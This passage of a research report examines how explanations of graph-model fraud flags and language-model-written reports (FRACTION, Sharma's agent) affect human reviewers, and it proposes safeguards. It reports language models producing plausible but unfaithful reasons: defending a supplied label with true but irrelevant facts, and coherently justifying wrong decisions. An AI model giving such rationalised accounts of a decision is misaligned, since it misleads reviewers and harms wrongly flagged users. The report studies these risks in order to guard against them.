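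This arithmetic doesn't show how often such loops occur on real platforms. Ties to ordinary accounts also weaken them. If H had two other friends with scores of 0.1, H's score would be only 0.27 after the mistake, so people with few ties are the most exposed. A platform can limit the damage by recording where each mark came from. If C wins an appeal, the platform can then rescore T, H and everyone else whose score used the mark.

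### Defences

#### Explanations with a guarantee

Li, Pang and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces XGNNCert, an explainer whose results provably change only so much when somebody alters a limited number of ties. It relies on voting:

1. Sort every possible tie in the network, whether or not it exists, into 70 groups using a fixed rule.
2. Make 70 versions of the network. Each has the real ties from one group, plus filler made of all the possible ties in about 30% of the other groups.
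3. Run the GNN on every version and take the majority's prediction.
4. Run an explainer on the versions that agree with the majority. Each version votes for the ties it ranks highly, and the real ties with the most votes form the explanation.

The filler is the same whatever the real network looks like, so changing one real tie affects only one version. Changing $M$ ties can therefore take at most $M$ votes from a named tie and give at most $M$ to a rival. Leaving aside how the method breaks draws, a named tie stays ahead if

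$$n_{\text{named}} - n_{\text{rival}} > 2M$$

where $n$ is the number of votes. If a named tie has 40 votes and its closest rival has 31, no four changes can reverse their order, because the worst outcome is 36 against 35. A fifth change could.

On small synthetic networks containing a house-shaped pattern, the method guaranteed that at least two of the correct ties would stay in the explanation after an average of 6.2 changes, whatever those changes were. The other named ties could still be wrong. In practice, the method did better than the guarantee. Against the changes that had altered so many explanations in the 2024 experiments, between 0% and 7% of its named ties changed, compared with 48% to 84% for an earlier defence called V-InfoR.

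Li, Pang and colleagues write that XGNNCert keeps the accuracy of the original explainers, but this holds better for synthetic networks than for molecules. With the standard settings and PGExplainer, the share of named ties that were correct fell from 55% to 47% on one set of molecules and from 53% to 37% on another. XGNNCert also takes about 70 times as much computation as the underlying explainer, although the runs can happen in parallel. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. The test networks averaged 10 to 21 nodes, but for an account with 40,000 others within two steps, the filler alone would come to tens of billions of ties.

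XGNNCert also can't yet explain a flag on an individual account. It works for models that classify whole networks, and the researchers leave models that classify individual nodes to future work because XGNNCert's way of dividing the network does not suit them. Even if that changes, the guarantee covers only the explanation's stability, so if the explainer wrongly names C in the original network, the voting could preserve the mistake.

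#### Agreement across runs

An easier defence is to run the explainer several times and keep only the ties that appear in most runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that the tie to A appears in 90% of runs and the tie to C in 20%. If a platform runs the explainer ten times and keeps ties that appear at least eight times, the tie to A has a 93% chance of being kept, and the tie to C has a chance of less than one in 10,000. Collecting every account named in any run would instead put innocent neighbours at greater risk, because C's chance of being named would rise from 20% in a single run to 89% across ten.

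For models with built-in explanations, *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports that combining several models reduces the inconsistency. In *Robust Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Graph Curvatures*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the explanations being combined can contradict one another when they come from different models or inputs. They also note that retraining a model to make its explanations more robust produces a different model from the one that made the decision. To explain T's flag, a platform should therefore run the explainer repeatedly on the model that flagged T. With GNNExplainer, ten runs for each of 100,000 flags would take about three and a half days on one graphics processor.

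Agreement filters out random errors only. An explainer that names C because of how it handles gradients will name C in all ten runs.

#### Confidence scores

In *Is Your Explanation Reliable*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose ConfExplainer, which attaches a confidence score to each explanation. A platform could withhold explanations with low scores, or tell the reviewer to start from the account's own record. The confidence score needs a clear label, though, because a hurried reviewer could easily read "90% confident" as a 90% chance that A is a criminal, when it refers to the explanation of T's score.

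#### Being named is never enough

The simplest protection is a rule that the platform may not act against an account just because it appears in another account's explanation. A reviewer who sees account C there may look into it, but needs evidence from C's own records before marking or restricting it. The platform should also exclude C's appearance in the explanation from the model's features and training labels to prevent a feedback loop.

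This rule takes almost no computation and works even when the explainer is wrong. It also covers the spammer's victims. Better explainers can't protect them, because even a perfectly faithful explanation would name them. But the rule depends on reviewers following it, and a reviewer who opens C's account expecting to find fraud may judge the account more harshly.

The rule allows collective evidence, so a platform can still investigate organised groups whose members look harmless individually. For example, a hundred accounts that each claim one discount may show nothing unusual in their own records. If the platform believes one person runs them all, it can check logins, devices and payment details for signs of shared control. If it suspects a merchant of recruiting fake customers, it can count how many of them show the same warning sign, as He and Loh did at Grab. Both kinds of evidence are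 in the platform's records, so a reviewer can check them and the accused can dispute them.

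## What happens when reviewers act on explanations?

Many safeguards against wrongful bans depend on a human reviewer who checks a flag before the platform acts. An explanation helps if it makes the reviewer better at telling correct flags from wrong ones, but it might only make them more confident, or more willing to approve every flag. The comparison with eBay's experts measured whether they agreed with the explainer, not whether its explanations improved their decisions. Other researchers have tested decisions directly, using card fraud, hateful posts and simpler tasks. None of them used a graph model's explanation of a flagged account, so applying their results to social networks is an inference.

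### Fraud analysts with different explainers

Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts led to different conclusions. In both, the analysts reviewed purchases that a large online retailer's model, a collection of decision trees, could not classify with confidence.

In the first experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports that the analysts were right 62% of the time when they saw only the purchase details and 51% when they also saw the model's score. Adding an explanation seemed to recover part of this loss, raising accuracy to between 57% and 60%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

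*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) then made the test more like the analysts' real work. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague. Each of the seven conditions covered 500 purchases. Three used real explainers, which listed the six features that most affected the score. Two were controls, one listing random features and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase's timestamp.

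| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Innocent purchases blocked | Revenue lost to mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 | 82.2% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| Plus TreeSHAP | 67 | 81.9% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Plus TreeInterpreter | 66 | 80.9% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Plus LIME | 58 | 83.2% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| Plus random features | 56 | 82.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
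| Plus irrelevant features | 62 | 81.2% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without measurably improving their decisions, though the analysts felt better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They rated the random and irrelevant lists lower than the real explanations, but their decisions were about as good with either.

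The last column of the table weights errors by the retailer's priorities, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the purchase's value and a wrongly blocked customer as a loss of 0.8 times that value. LIME does worst on this measure, even though analysts using it blocked the fewest legitimate purchases. A platform that considered a wrongful ban worse than a missed spammer might rank the explainers differently, although the differences between them were not statistically significant.

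The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in sequence, so practice may have affected the results. They saw the fake explanations last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

### Moderators with structured explanations

In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of the abuse. Highlighting cut the average decision time of 18.1 seconds by 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%. The general description made no difference, and only 8% of moderators said they used it consistently.

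To imitate a model's mistakes, the researchers included some posts that broke no rule and some hateful posts with a wrong explanation. Explanations did not significantly change the moderators' accuracy on either kind. Experienced moderators can therefore resist a wrong explanation, at least when reading one post is enough to judge the case.

Checking a flag on account T would take much longer than checking a flag on a single post, because the evidence is spread across T's messages, logins and ties. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a theory that people accept a model's answer unchecked when checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. If so, wrong explanations could mislead reviewers of accounts more easily than reviewers of single posts.

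Explanations help with some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text, and found that all three kinds of explanation in the experiment reliably improved their decisions. It also estimated that most of the possible benefit would come from helping people use the information in the case itself.

### When the model is wrong

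An explanation should make people trust correct advice more and wrong advice less, but in recent experiments explanations often made people follow both more. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions became more accurate overall, as expected when the advice is usually right, but they did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

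Some participants also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on photos and the other on the car's specifications. They followed the advice more often when the assessments agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate a correct answer. A reviewer could make a similar mistake with account T by treating a high score and an explanation that names A and B as two pieces of evidence, when both come from the same calculation.

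In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their confidence rose.

Written explanations had a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw its written explanation. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the model more often when it gave a neutrally worded explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions.

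If an explanation makes reviewers approve more flags, both correct and incorrect, its effect depends on the share of flags that are correct. Suppose reviewers approve an extra 5% of each kind. Out of 2,000 flags with 90% precision, they would approve flags on 90 more malicious accounts and 10 more innocent ones. With 45% precision, as in the earlier example of a platform with a million accounts, they would approve flags on 45 more malicious accounts and 55 more innocent ones.

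### Reports written by language models

A list of ties and weights is hard to read, so some researchers have a language model write a report instead. *FRACTION* (Soh, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, developed partly at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. It works in three steps:

1. The system receives an item, such as a review, together with a risk label that marks it as risky or not. It also gets a list of the item's neighbours, with the first 220 characters of each neighbour's record.
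2. A language model chooses which neighbours to read further, in up to ten rounds.
3. It writes a report that covers the item's content, its other data, its neighbours and an overall assessment.

A second language model, GPT-5.5, grades each report from 1 to 5 on five criteria and combines the grades:

$$q = 0.35\,s_{\text{support}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{graph}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{help}} + 0.10\,s_{\text{label}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{concise}}$$

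The criteria are whether the report makes claims that the records support, uses neighbours correctly, would help a reviewer, agrees with the label, and is concise. The system's training uses the same criteria. A large model writes sample reports, and a smaller model learns from those that score at least 4.

| Dataset | FRACTION | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3.71 | 1.93–2.69 |
| Amazon reviews | 4.17 | 1.91–2.56 |
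| Companies on an advertising platform | 4.10 | 2.13–3.03 |

These are large improvements, and the system takes only five or six seconds per review. A reviewer who has to make sense of 100 neighbours would probably find such a summary useful. The scores depend heavily on the grader, though, and Soh and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on only 20 reports from each review dataset. The rank correlation was 0.72 for Yelp and 0.46 for Amazon, where 1 means identical rankings.

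### True statements that are not the reason

A report is grounded if its factual claims match the platform's records, but a grounded report may not be faithful to the detector. Suppose T linked to an online shop three times last month and A linked to it once. A report on T might include the sentence, "This account repeatedly promoted a shop that a connected account also promoted." Both facts are true, but the model in the four-account example did not use any posts. It flagged T because A and B have high suspicion values.

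FRACTION's grading doesn't detect this problem. Soh and colleagues call their first criterion "faithfulness", but it measures groundedness, meaning whether the records support the report's claims. The system receives only a label, so its report could match a detector's reasons only by coincidence. For the Amazon reviews, there was no detector. Soh and colleagues labelled a review risky if it had at least one helpfulness vote and fewer than half of its votes were favourable, so a review whose only vote was unfavourable would count as risky.

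GraphNarrator, one of the rival methods, turns the parts of the network that influenced a GNN's prediction into text. It scored 2.19 on Yelp and 2.08 on Amazon. Soh and colleagues suggest that it picked neighbours that were less useful for an explanation. But none of the scoring criteria measure whether a report matches the model, so the scores can't show whether GraphNarrator's reports matched it better.

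### Would the system defend a wrong flag?

Soh and colleagues did not test this. They had every method explain the dataset's label and never deliberately supplied a wrong one.

The grading discourages disagreement with the label. Suppose a report gets a 4 on each of the four criteria other than agreement with the label. If it gets a 5 for agreement, its total is 4.1, and the smaller model learns from it. If it says the records don't support the label and gets a 1 for agreement, its total is 3.7, and the training process discards it even if it was right.

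Language models are also good at arguing for whatever answer they are given. *EVADE* (2025) studied a task with three possible answers about how two sentences relate. People gave reasons for an average of 1.76 answers per question, while language models tended to give reasons for all three.

An active account is likely to contain posts that make its owner look malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of an ordinary person's posts look suspicious out of context. Someone with 100 posts then has an 87% chance of having at least one such post. If a system wrongly flags this person as malicious, it can quote that post accurately in its explanation.

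People also give reasons for conclusions they didn't reach. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered. A language model that writes a report for a given label is in a similar position, except that it never chooses the label.

Letting the language model disagree with the classifier doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language model 60 uncertain transactions from simulated payment data, half of them fraudulent. The model could look up each transaction's details, the accounts involved, the classifier's score and similar past cases before making its own decision. It got 39 cases right, compared with 43 for the classifier alone.

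The language model overruled the classifier eight times, each time to clear a transaction, and six of those decisions were wrong. In one, the classifier gave a fraudulent withdrawal a score of 0.677. The language model identified this score as the strongest evidence but cleared the withdrawal because it resembled a legitimate example more closely than a fraudulent one. The explanations for its wrong decisions were often coherent, so a reviewer can't judge a decision by how coherent its explanation is. Sixty simulated cases are too few to show how such systems perform in general.

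### How platforms could misuse generated reports

The risk with the most evidence is that reviewers will approve flags without scrutiny. Mishra, Marusich and their colleagues found that explanations made people follow AI advice more without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. But their participants were not professional moderators, and the professionals at Snapchat were not misled. None of these studies measured whether generated reports lead to more wrongful bans on a real platform, so that remains an inference.

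Judging an appeal against the generated reason is risky, though this is an inference from how such systems work. If T's owner is told that the problem was the shop links, they might show that the shop is honest and belongs to a friend. That answers the report, but the model would still flag T because of its ties to A and B. The platform could then generate another report with a different reason. An appeal reviewer who starts from the original report may also look only for evidence that supports it.

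Explanations could give a platform a pretext for removing an account, though this too is an inference and none of these studies documents a case. FRACTION explains a label whatever its source, so a platform that wanted to remove a critic, or to satisfy a government without saying so, could label the account risky and get a report full of accurate quotations. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to state the facts it relied on, so such a report would not comply, but a user who saw only the report could not tell.

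### Safeguards

#### Show evidence against the flag

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this idea with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and chose which law each post broke. One group had no help, another saw one recommended law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws.

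| Share who chose the right law | One recommendation with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 87% | 82% |
| When the AI was wrong | 46% | 74% |

The difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the difference when it was wrong is large. If we take the figures at face value, people would choose correctly more often with arguments on both sides whenever the AI was right less than about 86% of the time. Many detectors have lower precision than that.

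The evidence against flagging T would include the low suspicion value of T's own behaviour, its tie to C, and the fact that the model would not have flagged T without the tie to A.

Participants who saw arguments on both sides took longer to decide (a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for those who saw a single recommendation) and did not write better reasons for their reports. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one recommendation, although this difference could be due to chance. Arguments on both sides might help a reviewer decide whether T broke a rule, but there is no sign that they would lead to a milder penalty. The participants were members of the public, so professional reviewers might respond differently.

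#### Link each claim to the record

If a report cites 300 spam messages from T, the reviewer should be able to open them with one click. When checking is easier, reviewers have less reason to approve a flag without reading the evidence. The Snapchat moderators were fastest when the explanation pointed to particular words. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, those who said they relied less on the AI tended to use the underlying evidence more. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrust AI may prefer to check for themselves.

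A link to the evidence shows only that a claim in the report is supported. The reviewer also needs the detector's own explanation, labelled separately, to check whether the report correctly states why the account was flagged.

#### Test the system with wrong labels

To test whether reports help reviewers catch mistakes, a platform could take accounts that reviewers have already cleared, label them malicious, and have the system write reports on them. It could mix these cases into the reviewers' normal work without acting on the results. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 20% of these flags without a report and 30% with one. With 200 accounts in each group, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and it would mean the reports were making reviewers worse at catching mistakes.

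The developers could also change the training so that a report scores well for saying that the records don't support a label. Allowing that answer without rewarding it may not be enough. Sharma's language model could pass a case to a human, but never did so in 60 investigations.

#### Send disagreements to a person

Sharma proposes sending a case to a human when the language model disagrees with a fairly confident prediction from the classifier. The rule picked out two of the 60 cases, and the language model was wrong in both. However, Sharma designed the rule after seeing those cases, and it missed four of the six in which the language model wrongly overruled the classifier. The rule also can't help with a system like FRACTION, which has to agree with the label.

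#### Fix the reason before the appeal

Before it acts against an account, the platform can save the reason for its decision, with the date and the evidence. If the platform later generates a new report, the appeal reviewer can see that any new reasons in it played no part in the decision. The reviewer should read the user's reply and the account's records before any generated report. The platform should not allow the system that generated the report to decide the appeal.
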